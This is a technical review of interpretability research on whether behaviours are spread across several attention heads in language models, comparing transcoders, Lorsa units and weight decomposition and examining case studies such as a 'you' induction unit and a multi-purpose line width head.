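The features also looked worse, with many more of them attending between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the pattern of the feature's other token pairs. Jermyn and colleagues called the result "a moderate update for us towards attention superposition as a hypothesis". They presented all of this work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

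"Moderate" seems about right, because other arrangements of heads would also put the one-head version at a disadvantage. Exact copies would not, because they have the same pattern, so a feature tied to one head can reproduce the output of both with a larger decoder. But suppose two heads both repeat names, one mostly attending to nearby names and the other to distant ones. Their combined output is (A_1 + A_2)·X·V. A feature with free loadings can match this by giving each head a loading of 1, whereas the one-head version needs two features that differ only in their head.

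| How the two heads are related | Features needed with free loadings | Features needed with one head each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 |
| Same job, different patterns | 1 | 2 |
| One adds a signal at some tokens and the other subtracts it at others | 1 | 2 |
| Superposition | 1 per behaviour | Up to 2 per behaviour |

The case in the third row may be common. Through composition, two heads could produce the familiar transcoder features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, even if each head attends to only one of those positions. The training penalty favors low activity, which encourages merging two simple steps into one feature whenever possible.

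A ratio of two to four therefore suggests that a typical active feature combines the patterns of roughly two to four heads, but we can't tell why from the ratio.

Difficulty in training the one-head version could also account for part of the gap. It has to assign each feature entirely to one head, and a feature that starts on the wrong head may have no way to move gradually to a better one. One could test this by taking a fully trained ordinary transcoder, keeping only the best head for each feature, and continuing training. If the gap shrank a lot, part of it came from poor training rather than from the limit of one head per feature.

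Running the comparison on layers where the answer is known would also help. A researcher could replace each head of a small model with two noisy copies, which adds redundancy but no new behaviours, and measure how much L0 rises when each feature is tied to one head. Without such a reference point, it is hard to know whether a factor of two is large.

The qualitative difference is also ambiguous, because combined patterns could look cleaner than single ones for two reasons. In superposition, they should look cleaner because a head's pattern includes attention that belongs to other features, and a second head can help cancel it. Averaging two noisy copies of the same pattern also makes it cleaner.

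### Sharing between layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for behaviours shared between layers, this time with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder compresses its input into a few active features and reconstructs the input from them. They applied theirs to value vectors, the narrow vectors that a head computes at each source token before attention moves information between tokens. One autoencoder covered all the heads in layer 4, another covered all the heads in layer 10, and a third covered both layers.

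They added the L0s of the two single-layer autoencoders and compared the total with the L0 of the joint autoencoder. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. At the same L0, its normalised MSE was about 0.3 lower. They considered this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

Half is striking because it is the most the joint autoencoder could save by merging features in pairs, one from each layer, and it would save that much only if nearly every active feature had a partner. We would expect a lot of overlap between these layers anyway. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 because they had the clearest induction heads, so the two layers were probably more alike than most. The residual stream also carries information forward, so if layer 4 can read from a token that it is a surname, layer 10 usually can too.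 The value vectors of both layers would then contain "surname", even if one layer's heads used it for induction and the other's for something unrelated.

The way they combined the errors may also have favoured the joint autoencoder. They added the two layers' normalised MSEs and divided by √2. If the normalised MSE is the fraction of variance left unexplained, and each layer has an error of 0.5, this gives 0.71, whereas a joint autoencoder that made exactly the same mistakes would score 0.5 if the two layers have equal variance. The formula would be fair under some other definitions of normalised MSE, so the size of the advantage depends on which one they used.

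Even if the advantage is as large as it looks, value vectors are weaker evidence about attention behaviours than the transcoders, because they describe what can be moved from a token, while the transcoders' features include the movement itself.

### Learning new attention patterns

Transcoders borrow the original attention patterns because an earlier plan to learn new ones had not worked. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to imitate a layer with a much wider one, made of many heads that were each as simple as possible. Every head in this replacement layer would then be one attentional feature. They designed a penalty for it:

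```
[ N(W_QK) · N(W_OV) ]^β          with β between 1/2 and 1
```

N is the nuclear norm, which adds up a matrix's singular values, so it grows with both the strength of a matrix and its rank. The range for β is there because the penalty has to split some heads and keep others whole. Take β = 3/4, and suppose every independent direction has strength 1:

| What the original layer does | Penalty if kept in one head | Penalty if split |
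|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated skip-trigrams | 4^0.75 = 2.8 | 2.0 with one head each |
| Induction that matches on 10 directions and copies 10 | 100^0.75 = 31.6 | 56.2 with ten heads that each copy one direction |
| One skip-trigram | 1.0 | 1.2 with two heads that each write half the output |

So the penalty would separate unrelated rules, keep a broad behaviour such as induction together, and discourage several heads from sharing one rule. A replacement layer trained this way could have given a fairly direct count of the behaviours in the original layer.

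Jermyn and colleagues found some replacement heads for particular skip-trigrams and some that seemed to do induction, but the results were always messy. They thought the most likely cause was poor optimisation. Large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, there were many settings to choose, and they had no clear measure for comparing attempts. They still thought the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily.

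He and colleagues published a working version of the idea that same month, with some compromises. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones, which they call attention units. Each unit reads one direction from the source tokens and writes one direction at the current token:

```
z^h_i     =  Σ_j  A^h_ij · ( w_v^h · x_j )

output_i  =  Σ  z^h_i · w_o^h          over the K units with the largest z
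```

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

He et al. wanted to give each unit its own narrow QK circuit, but making the circuits narrower than those of the original heads hurt performance badly. They kept the full width and saved parameters by having groups of units share a QK circuit, with 64 units per group in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each group therefore closely resembles an ordinary head whose output dimensions have been separated and made sparse. Units in the same group often, but not always, did related things.

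Performance also fell sharply when a layer had fewer separate QK circuits than the original had heads. The original layer produces its output with 12 attention patterns, so 12 patterns are enough to copy it, however many behaviours each one mixes together. The drop therefore doesn't show that the layer has only as many behaviours as heads.

Another experiment by He and colleagues is more informative because it resembles Anthropic's one-head comparison. They fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, which tied each Lorsa unit to one original head because every unit uses a single attention pattern. The layer then left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned its QK circuits from a random start and 11.2% when it learned them starting from the original ones.

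Learning new patterns therefore removed only about a tenth of the error, which seems much smaller than a factor of two to four. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because He et al. fixed the number of active units and measured error, while Jermyn et al. fixed the error and measured L0. If adding active features reduces error slowly, a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in L0. Both groups could settle this by publishing full curves of error against L0 for the same layer.

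### How many heads a Lorsa unit uses

A Lorsa unit has no head loadings, so He and colleagues had to work out afterwards which original heads it corresponds to. They expressed each original head's output as a weighted sum of the outputs of all the Lorsa units in the layer, and averaged the weights over more than a million tokens of text. Each weight measures how much of a unit comes from that head. For any one unit, the weights from all the heads add up to roughly 1, because the units together nearly reproduce the layer's output.

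They then counted the smallest number of heads that together account for more than 90% of a unit. In Pythia-160M the results were:

| Original heads needed to pass 90% | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

The paper's main text cites this analysis for the claim that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. By the analysis's own definition, about half are, and 25% is the share that needs three or more heads. There was no clear trend across layers.

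These proportions imply an average of at least 1.9 heads per unit, which is close to the lower end of the factor that Jermyn and colleagues found in a different model. The agreement is encouraging, but the count depends heavily on the 90% threshold:

| How a unit divides over 12 heads | Heads counted |
|---|---|
| 92% in one head, 8% in another | 1 |
| 85% in one head, 15% in another | 2 |
| 50% in each of two heads | 2 |
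| 85% in one head, the rest spread evenly over the other eleven | 5 |

The last unit belongs to one head for most purposes, and the other heads' small contributions could be errors in the fit. The full distribution of shares would be more useful than the count.

A bigger problem is that one behaviour may be split over several units. As Luger and colleagues point out, Lorsa units, transcoder features and the features of attention-output autoencoders can each write only a single direction. An induction head copies thousands of different tokens, which takes many directions, so all three methods have to split it into multiple units. In Pythia-160M, for example, separate Lorsa units handle induction on "ve", on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian.

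Splitting one behaviour into many units can distort the count badly. For example, a layer might have ten behaviours. Nine of them write one direction each and have a head of their own. The tenth is induction, which two heads share and which splits into 300 units. Then 300 of the 309 units (97%) are spread over two heads, although only one of the ten behaviours is. Such splitting would produce the nearly identical head loadings of many induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoders.

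Units can also divide a single job in less obvious ways. When Llama-3.1-8B is given "36+62=", three Lorsa units bring the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. This could reasonably count as one behaviour or three, and any estimate of how many behaviours share a layer's heads depends on which count is used.

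### Older and newer tools

The idea that features might be spread over heads influenced these tools from early on. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, rather than on one head's output, so that a feature made from several heads would still appear as a single feature.

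Each head occupies its own stretch of that vector, so they could also estimate how much each head contributes to a feature. They divided the length of the feature's decoder within each head's stretch by the sum of these lengths over all heads. If the lengths are 3 for one head, 1 for another and 0 for the rest, the shares are 75% and 25%. In GPT-2 Small, the autoencoders usually had about 20 or fewer active features, and replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of that layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

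Jermyn and colleagues also tried these autoencoders but generally preferred transcoders. Different heads can produce the same autoencoder feature on different prompts, so the feature has no fixed assignment to heads. It also shows only where information arrives, not where it came from.

Kissane and colleagues also found that heads that look redundant can have different roles. Language models have surprisingly many induction heads. Based on the autoencoder features, some of these heads appeared to act mostly when a long stretch of text is being repeated, and others after a short match. Further tests supported this. Both kinds of head could contribute to a feature such as "'board' comes next by induction". Averaged over many texts, the feature would then appear spread over several heads, even if only one head produced it at any given moment.

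He and colleagues found that most of their Lorsa units, and most features of comparable attention-output autoencoders, never activated. In the project history of its software library *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, attributes this to the low rank of attention outputs, which occupy relatively few directions in the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a remedy that assigns an equal share of the Lorsa units to each original head and initializes them in the directions that head uses.

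This could affect measurements of superposition, because units that start inside one head may tend to stay there. The new method might therefore find less spreading across heads in the same layer. If both starting points gave about the same proportions, those proportions would be more likely to reflect the layer than the training procedure.

The main successor in 2026 is the Complete Replacement Model, which OpenMOSS introduced in February. It combines Lorsa for the attention layers with transcoders for the layers of neurons, so researchers can trace a computation through the whole model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the version for Qwen3-1.7B also shows which pairs of query and key features make a Lorsa unit attend where it does. He et al. had already identified query and key features for individual units in 2025. Comparing these features with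 those that drive each original head would help check whether a unit that spans two heads attends for the same reason in both.

By contrast, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a transcoder divided by head. This makes individual heads easier to describe, but describing each head separately can't reveal a feature that exists only in the sum of several heads.

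### A unit for the word "you"

He and colleagues describe one spread-out unit in enough detail to test these explanations on it. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, a Lorsa unit does induction for the word "you". If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank", the unit attends from the second "thank" back to "you" and raises the logit of "you". It does the same with other words that often come before "you", such as "with" and "do". Two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to the unit.

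Both heads are known to do induction. He et al. measured how much each head in the model contributes to induction in general. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, by far the highest, and head 5.7 scored 0.62.

These numbers count against the simplest kind of redundancy. If head 5.7 were just a weaker copy of head 5.0, you might expect every induction unit to divide in the same proportion as the scores, about 87% to 13%. The "you" unit divides almost equally. But the induction score measures an effect on the model's predictions, while the split measures a share of the layer's output, so they needn't match exactly. At least four explanations remain:

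| Explanation | What the two heads would do for "you" |
|---|---|
| Partial redundancy | Both attend to the earlier "you" and write the same thing, though they overlap less for other words |
| Division by context | Head 5.0 produces the unit in some texts and head 5.7 in others |
| One broad behaviour in two heads | Both attend to the earlier "you", and each writes a different part of the output because copying needs more than 64 dimensions |
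| Superposition | Both take part along with other behaviours, and those behaviours cause errors in each other |

The third explanation involves a shortage of dimensions rather than attention patterns. Two heads with the same pattern act as a single head of twice the width, so features don't have to interfere if the combined width is enough.

So far the "you" unit is a poor candidate for the kind of example Luger and colleagues want, which should be hard to understand from any single head, because someone who looked at head 5.0 or head 5.7 alone would see induction. The two heads may still share other behaviours that are harder to recognise, but the roughly equal split is not evidence that they do.

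### Telling superposition from redundancy

Averages over a million tokens cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the outputs of the two heads on individual texts could. The easiest explanation to check is that the heads handle different contexts. This is the case if each head's share is near 100% on some texts and near 0% on others. If both shares are near 50% on most texts, the heads work together.

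In that case, the next thing to compare is what each head writes. Let o_1 and o_2 be the two heads' outputs at a position where the unit is active:

```
R   =   |o_1 + o_2|²  /  ( |o_1|² + |o_2|² )
```

R is 2 if both heads write the same vector, 1 if their outputs are at right angles, and 0 if they cancel completely. A value near 2 would be good evidence of redundancy. Lower values are harder to interpret:

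| Arrangement | R |
|---|---|
| Two heads that write the same thing | 2 |
| Two heads that write different parts of a broad behaviour | 1 |
| The pentagon, with each feature writing to its own dimension | 1 |
| "Keep … on going" in the made-up example with two heads | 0.06 |
| The July 2023 skip-trigram algorithm when [0] is absent | 0 |

The pentagon has the same value as an arrangement with no interference, and an algorithm that Anthropic doubted was superposition has the lowest value. Removing one head is a similarly limited test. If the heads are redundant, removing one should weaken the prediction of "you" without otherwise changing it. If removing head 5.7 makes head 5.0 promote an unrelated word, the two heads were cancelling something, but heads in the July algorithm also cancel each other's effects.

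Superposition differs from the alternatives in that behaviours interfere with each other. To test for this, a researcher could choose another unit that depends on heads 5.0 and 5.7, but in different proportions, and find texts where that unit is active but there is no reason to predict "you". Under superposition, the two heads would still write a little of the "you" direction. The amount should depend predictably on how similar the two units' head loadings are, and it should disappear for units that use other heads. Redundant heads would show no such relationship.

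To be good evidence of superposition, the disturbance has to be a false signal rather than a weakened one, because any two behaviours in the same head compete for its attention, and one can weaken the other without superposition. The researcher would also have to merge units that belong to one broad behaviour. Otherwise, two units that both perform part of induction could appear to interfere only because they belong to the same behaviour.

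Another kind of test would vary the number of heads. If heads share behaviours because the model has too few heads, retraining it with more should spread each behaviour over fewer of them. If the sharing is instead redundant, the model should perform just as well with fewer heads per behaviour.

Some evidence supports the second prediction. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained language models to attend to far fewer tokens without losing performance. On a copying task, the retrained versions of GPT-2 and OLMo needed substantially fewer heads to account for 90% of the model's behaviour. At least some of the original spread was therefore unnecessary for copying, the kind of behaviour the "you" unit belongs to. But retraining may have made room for copying by pushing other behaviours closer together, and a test on copying alone would not detect that.

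## Looking for one confirmed case in a trained model

Tracing one behaviour in full through several heads would be more convincing than another average over a million tokens. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition. They also doubted that earlier toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads. A day later, Bushnaq and colleagues published a way to split a language model's weights into small pieces, and used it to describe three attention behaviours that involve more than one head. These examples are the closest anyone has come to a confirmed case, but they probably don't show superposition in the strict sense.

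### From "significant evidence" to a suspicion

Adam Jermyn, Rodrigo Luger and Joshua Batson worked on both the May 2026 paper and the more confident April 2025 update, so the two publications don't come from opposing camps. The 2025 result describes 100,000 features taken together and doesn't identify which of them, if any, are in superposition, so even someone who accepts it has no specific example to point to.

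The tone does seem to have changed, though. In 2025, the team gave the result extra weight because their transcoders combine attention patterns the same way the January 2024 toy model does. If that toy model doesn't resemble real heads, this reason for the extra weight no longer holds, although the measured gap remains.

Luger and colleagues would welcome either of two kinds of example. The first is a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear across a few heads that attend between the same tokens. The made-up rule "keep … on going" would qualify, because the push towards "going" looks like noise in each head and stands out only in their sum.

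The second kind would be hidden in weak activations. Luger and colleagues are thinking of a feature for Hebrew script that Anthropic found in a small model in 2023. Many neurons responded a little to Hebrew, but each responded more strongly to something else, so nobody would have found the feature by looking at what activated each neuron most. The equivalent in attention would be 20 heads that each give 5% of their attention to a certain token and write the same thing when they do. Together they would write as much as one head that gives the token all its attention. But if you looked at the examples where each head attends most strongly, you would find 20 other behaviours, all easy to interpret.

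### Three jobs in one head

HeadVis, the tool the May paper is named after, shows what a head attends to across a large sample of text rather than on one chosen task. It can also break an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the source token.

A simple case from Claude Haiku 3.5 is an induction head that works on rhymes. In a poem, this head attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The pair of features that contributes most to the attention score is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction. This behaviour does not seem to need a second head.

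The line width head, in one of the model's early layers, turned out to have three unrelated behaviours:

| Behaviour | Current token | Source token |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | a line break | an earlier line break |

Anthropic's researchers knew about the third from earlier work on how the model decides where to break a line. They noticed the other two by reading examples.

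Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors on the token pairs for which it writes most. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets.

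They treat this as a hint rather than a test, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. Still, few of the examples they read fell outside the three behaviours, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet for this head, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

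When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the examples and the feature pairs had both suggested that it covers the whole range. They don't explain the cut-off. Perhaps another head handles the remaining 13 years, which would be an odd split but not superposition. Either way, the result is a warning for anyone who thinks they have found a confirmed case, because a description can fit every example they have read and still be wrong about inputs they haven't tried.

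The line width head could also be in superposition, but its three behaviours don't require it. They start from different current tokens, so one head can carry out all three without conflict. This doesn't settle whether other heads share the behaviours. A natural first step would be to check which other heads in the layer attend from "776" to "1", but Luger and colleagues report no such comparison for this head.

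The same head belongs to the group of line-breaking heads that Luger and colleagues rule out as an example of the first kind, because each head can be understood on its own. Heads in the previous layer count characters, and the line width head composes with them, using their output to compute the line's length.

Researchers had already found heads with several jobs. In 2023, Jett Janiak and others described a polysemantic head in a four-layer transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that heads don't always match single computations. That year, other researchers found extra behaviours in a "successor head", whose main job is to turn an item in a series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles, which appears to count every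 head except the 14 with a plausible single job.

### One job that looks like many

The answer selection head gave the opposite result. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that this head attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but in ordinary text, none of its strongest examples involved such questions. The head seems to have a more general role, helping the model repeat something from earlier in the text by attending to whatever the model has already marked as relevant.

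Principal component analysis did not help, because the vectors formed one continuous cloud. The feature pairs were more informative but also more confusing, because the OV circuit copied what was stored at the source token in every example, while the features that drove the attention differed completely between examples. For instance, the feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" never occurred together with the feature that marks relevant content in a sentiment task.

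So the head might have one behaviour, or many that share a template. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked at which other features then pointed in nearly the same direction. These were features for other kinds of relevant content. They are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. When Luger and colleagues did the same with a feature for years in the line width head, all its neighbours were about years.

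Their best guess is that the answer selection head has a single behaviour. They are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test on new examples.

How features are counted affects whether a layer appears to have more features than heads. This head has a great many features if each kind of relevant content counts separately, but only one if they all count as a single rule, in which case the apparent shortage of heads disappears. Learned features have the same problem. Luger and colleagues expect that a good decomposition would split the line width head into three features and leave the answer selection head as one broad feature. Existing methods can't represent the answer selection head this way because each of their features writes in only one direction.

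### An attention edge that makes no sense

The last case study is the most useful warning about the first kind of example. A head in a middle layer attends between places and people, at first seemingly without any rule, but a pattern appeared on made-up sentences. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was somewhere else. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the misplaced city than to any of the other four.

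The weights show why. Vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average is −0.47, compared with about 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives a low score to a country paired with its own cities, and attention goes elsewhere.

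That didn't explain one example in real text, where the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Taken alone, this is what you might expect from superposition: a head attends strongly to something for no apparent reason, and the rest of the explanation lies in other heads in the layer.

The real explanation involved another head, but one in an earlier layer. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned a Zambian charity called Chikumbuso. That head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head then treated "a" as a Zambian place that didn't belong with Ivory Coast. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention to "a" was 0.27.

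A head can therefore look senseless because of what earlier layers wrote at a position, even without any sharing inside its own layer. Anyone proposing a confirmed case would have to rule this out. This head still isn't fully explained, because some of its examples don't involve places.

### Splitting the weights instead of the outputs

Transcoders and similar tools learn new features that imitate a layer's output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides up the model's own weights. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six attention heads of dimension 128 per layer.

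VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

```
W   =   Σ_c  u_c · v_c^T   +   Δ
```

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, from its input and writes one direction, u_c. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap. A second network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. During training, VPD scales the pieces down and checks that the model's predictions barely change:

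```
W'  =   Σ_c  m_c · u_c · v_c^T   +   m_Δ · Δ          with m_c anywhere from g_c to 1
```

An important piece (g_c = 1) must stay as it is. Unimportant pieces (g_c = 0) can stay, shrink or disappear in any combination. VPD can't try every combination, so it uses random ones and ones that an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces per token low and discourage pieces that are important on many tokens, which helps separate unrelated jobs.

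The adversary matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 10, removing both changes nothing, so both look useless. But halving only the first lowers their total to −5, so VPD has to treat both as important. The two heads in the July 2023 skip-trigram algorithm cancel in this way when [0] is absent, and a test that only removed both together would not detect this.

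Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of how an explanation found without an adversary can fail. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping six pieces of the model and switching off all the other removable ones raised this to 0.895. But when an adversary switched some of those back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Similarly, finding a few heads that suffice for a behaviour is weak evidence that the other heads play no part.

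VPD has a clear advantage for counting features over sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which find more features when they are allowed more. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of available pieces, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time.

The decomposition's main weakness is that it isn't yet fully faithful to the model. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Stronger adversaries also break the decomposition. When an adversary searches for the worst combination of pieces, the divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps but 40.2 after 320, compared with 67.2 when all the weight matrices are set to zero.

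### Three behaviours in layer 1

Bushnaq and colleagues concentrated on layer 1, the second of the four, whose heads they number from 0 to 5. An attention score depends on query weights and key weights, so splitting both into pieces turns the score into a sum over pairs of pieces:

```
score^h_ij  =  Σ_c Σ_d  ( x_i · v_c ) · ( u_c^h · R · u_d^h ) · ( v_d · x_j )
```

Here c runs over query pieces and d over key pieces. The first factor measures how active the query piece is at the current token, and the last measures how active the key piece is at the source token. The middle factor differs between heads and includes a rotation R that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the same pair of pieces can favour nearby tokens in one head and distant ones in another.

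| Behaviour | Pieces | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to recent tokens | query 316 with key 329 | head 1 most strongly, and to some extent all the others except head 4 |
| Attend to punctuation and other boundaries | query 316 with key 119 | nearly all, at different distances |
| Attend from verbs such as "is" to "it" or "there" | query 308 with keys 218 and 485 | mainly head 3, with some help from head 5 |

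The evidence is best for the first behaviour. Both of its pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing query 316 weakened attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, but removing any other query piece did not visibly change the average pattern.

Query 316 also takes part in the second behaviour, so removing it affects both. To separate them, Bushnaq and colleagues left query 316 in place and removed only its interaction with key 329 from the attention scores. The attention to recent tokens then disappeared from all the heads that had shown it.

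They then asked whether the heads carry the same information from those tokens. They compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. The overlap was about the same as for random matrices, or slightly less. The directions the heads write to overlapped slightly more than chance. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information, perhaps because one head can't read enough.

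The sizes make this plausible. The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head can read at most 128 of them, so a single head could carry only a sixth of the previous token's vector, while five heads could carry up to 640 dimensions. But that would be one broad behaviour that needs more dimensions than a single head has, not several behaviours competing for the same heads. Unrelated heads would also show chance-level overlap, so the overlap can't show that these heads work together.

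In the second behaviour, key 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". It is important on 16% of tokens. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, head 4 to much more distant ones, and head 2 only weakly to very recent ones. Head 1 seems to attend more to the current token when that token is a boundary. The evidence comes from the weights and the pair's contributions to attention scores on sample texts, not from an ablation of key 119.

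A separate case study shows the first two behaviours working together. In the text "<u,v>", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". In layer 1, the attention from "v" to "<" depends on query 316 and both of its partners, keys 329 and 119. Removing the layer's relevant output pieces at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Doing the same in layer 2 lowers it to 0.02, but the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket, and the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279. Layer 2 attends to "<" partly because of information that layer 1 has already delivered, which is another case of composition, this time between layers. The ablations remove pieces that cover all six heads, so they don't show what any one head contributes.

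In the third and most specific behaviour, query 308 is active on most linking verbs, including "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually important only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Key 218 responds to "it". Key 485 responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The two keys tend to occur with many of the same value pieces, which suggests that they move similar information.

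The rule is crude, so the head can attend from a verb late in a passage to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Even if this counts as an error, nothing suggests that another behaviour causes it, so it isn't the interference that superposition predicts.

In the simplest examples, such as "it is", the token just before "is" is "it", so the first and third behaviours favour the same token. Phrases like "it certainly seems" separate the two behaviours better.

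### Sharing a behaviour or sharing an input?

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no query or key piece in layer 1 sits in a single head. They regard this only as weak evidence that the heads share computations, and there is good reason for caution, because VPD treats the weights of all six heads as one matrix. Suppose two heads both read the direction v, for completely different purposes:

```
query weights of head 1     =   a · v^T
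query weights of head 2     =   b · v^T

both heads stacked          =   (a, b) · v^T
```

The stacked matrix needs only one piece. If both heads need v on the same tokens, the penalty on the number of important pieces favours using one piece rather than two. That piece would span both heads, even though they share only an input.

This could easily apply to query 316, which is important almost all the time. A head that attends to recent tokens regardless of their content needs a constant signal in its queries. Six heads could share that signal and otherwise have nothing in common. Removing it would then disrupt all six at once, as the ablation did.

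Query 308 is better evidence in this respect, because its weights are large in head 3, smaller in head 5 and negligible in the others. VPD can evidently limit a piece to a few heads when the weights are concentrated there. But both heads could attend to "it" independently, and a later layer could use their outputs for different things.

Researchers could find out more with two fairly simple experiments. The first is to remove query 308 from head 3 alone, then from head 5 alone, then from both, and measure the effect on the model's predictions each time. This is possible because each piece divides cleanly into one section per head. If the heads form one behaviour, removing both should have an effect that couldn't be predicted from the separate removals, or the separate removals should at least disrupt the same predictions. The second experiment is to train a version of VPD in which each piece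 must stay within one head. The increase in the number of important pieces would measure how much ordinary VPD gains from crossing heads, much like Jermyn and colleagues' comparison with transcoders.

### How the cases do on the checklist

None of the cases from either paper passes all four tests for attention superposition. The first three tests give these results:

| Case | More incompatible features than heads? | Does a feature need several heads? | Do features cause errors in each other? |
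|---|---|---|---|
| Line width head | No, its behaviours start from different tokens | Unknown | None reported |
| Answer selection head | Probably not, if it has one behaviour | Unknown | None reported |
| Line-breaking heads | No, each has its own step | Only the task as a whole does | None reported |
| Recent tokens | Unknown | Several take part, but nobody removed them one at a time | None reported |
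| Boundaries | Unknown | Several take part, at different distances | None reported |
| "It is" and "there is" | Unknown | Two take part, one of them much more than the other | None reported |

The fourth test is whether a simpler algorithm could do the whole task exactly with the same number of heads. Applying it requires knowing the layer's whole task, which nobody knows for a trained language model.

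Bushnaq and colleagues note that some people use "superposition" for any computation that several heads share. The cases from the small model clearly meet this loose definition, since several heads take part in one behaviour and head 3 takes part in all three. But they "prefer to reserve that term" for layers with more computations than the heads that carry them out, which they say might not happen in general. They don't claim to have found superposition in this strict sense, and their three behaviours in a layer of six heads don't show it.

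Counting pieces can overstate or understate the number of behaviours. Layer 1 uses 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces, all far more than six. However, one broad behaviour may need many pieces, because each piece reads and writes a single direction, and one piece can also serve more than one behaviour, as query 316 does for two.

It would be more useful to count how many different attention patterns the layer needs at the same position. Query 316 is active at nearly every token and could combine with many of the 48 key pieces, each of which points to a different set of source tokens. Six heads can produce only six patterns, so the layer may well need more than it has. But most attention scores in the layer seem to involve query 316 or key 329, so a few broad patterns may account for most of what the heads do.

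Layer 1 is also an unlikely place to find crowding. Including its neurons, it uses 848 pieces, compared with 1,943 in layer 2 and more than 3,400 in each of the other two layers. About 19 of its pieces are important on an average token, compared with 92 in layer 3. A search for superposition in this model should probably start with layer 3, where many more mechanisms share six heads.

### Searching more heads

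Researchers can now search without access to Anthropic's own models. In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that people could use HeadVis on the website Neuronpedia to explore more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Goodfire has also released the code for its method. The October 2026 version of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper still describes the same three behaviours and uses the term "attention head superposition" for layers with more computations than heads.

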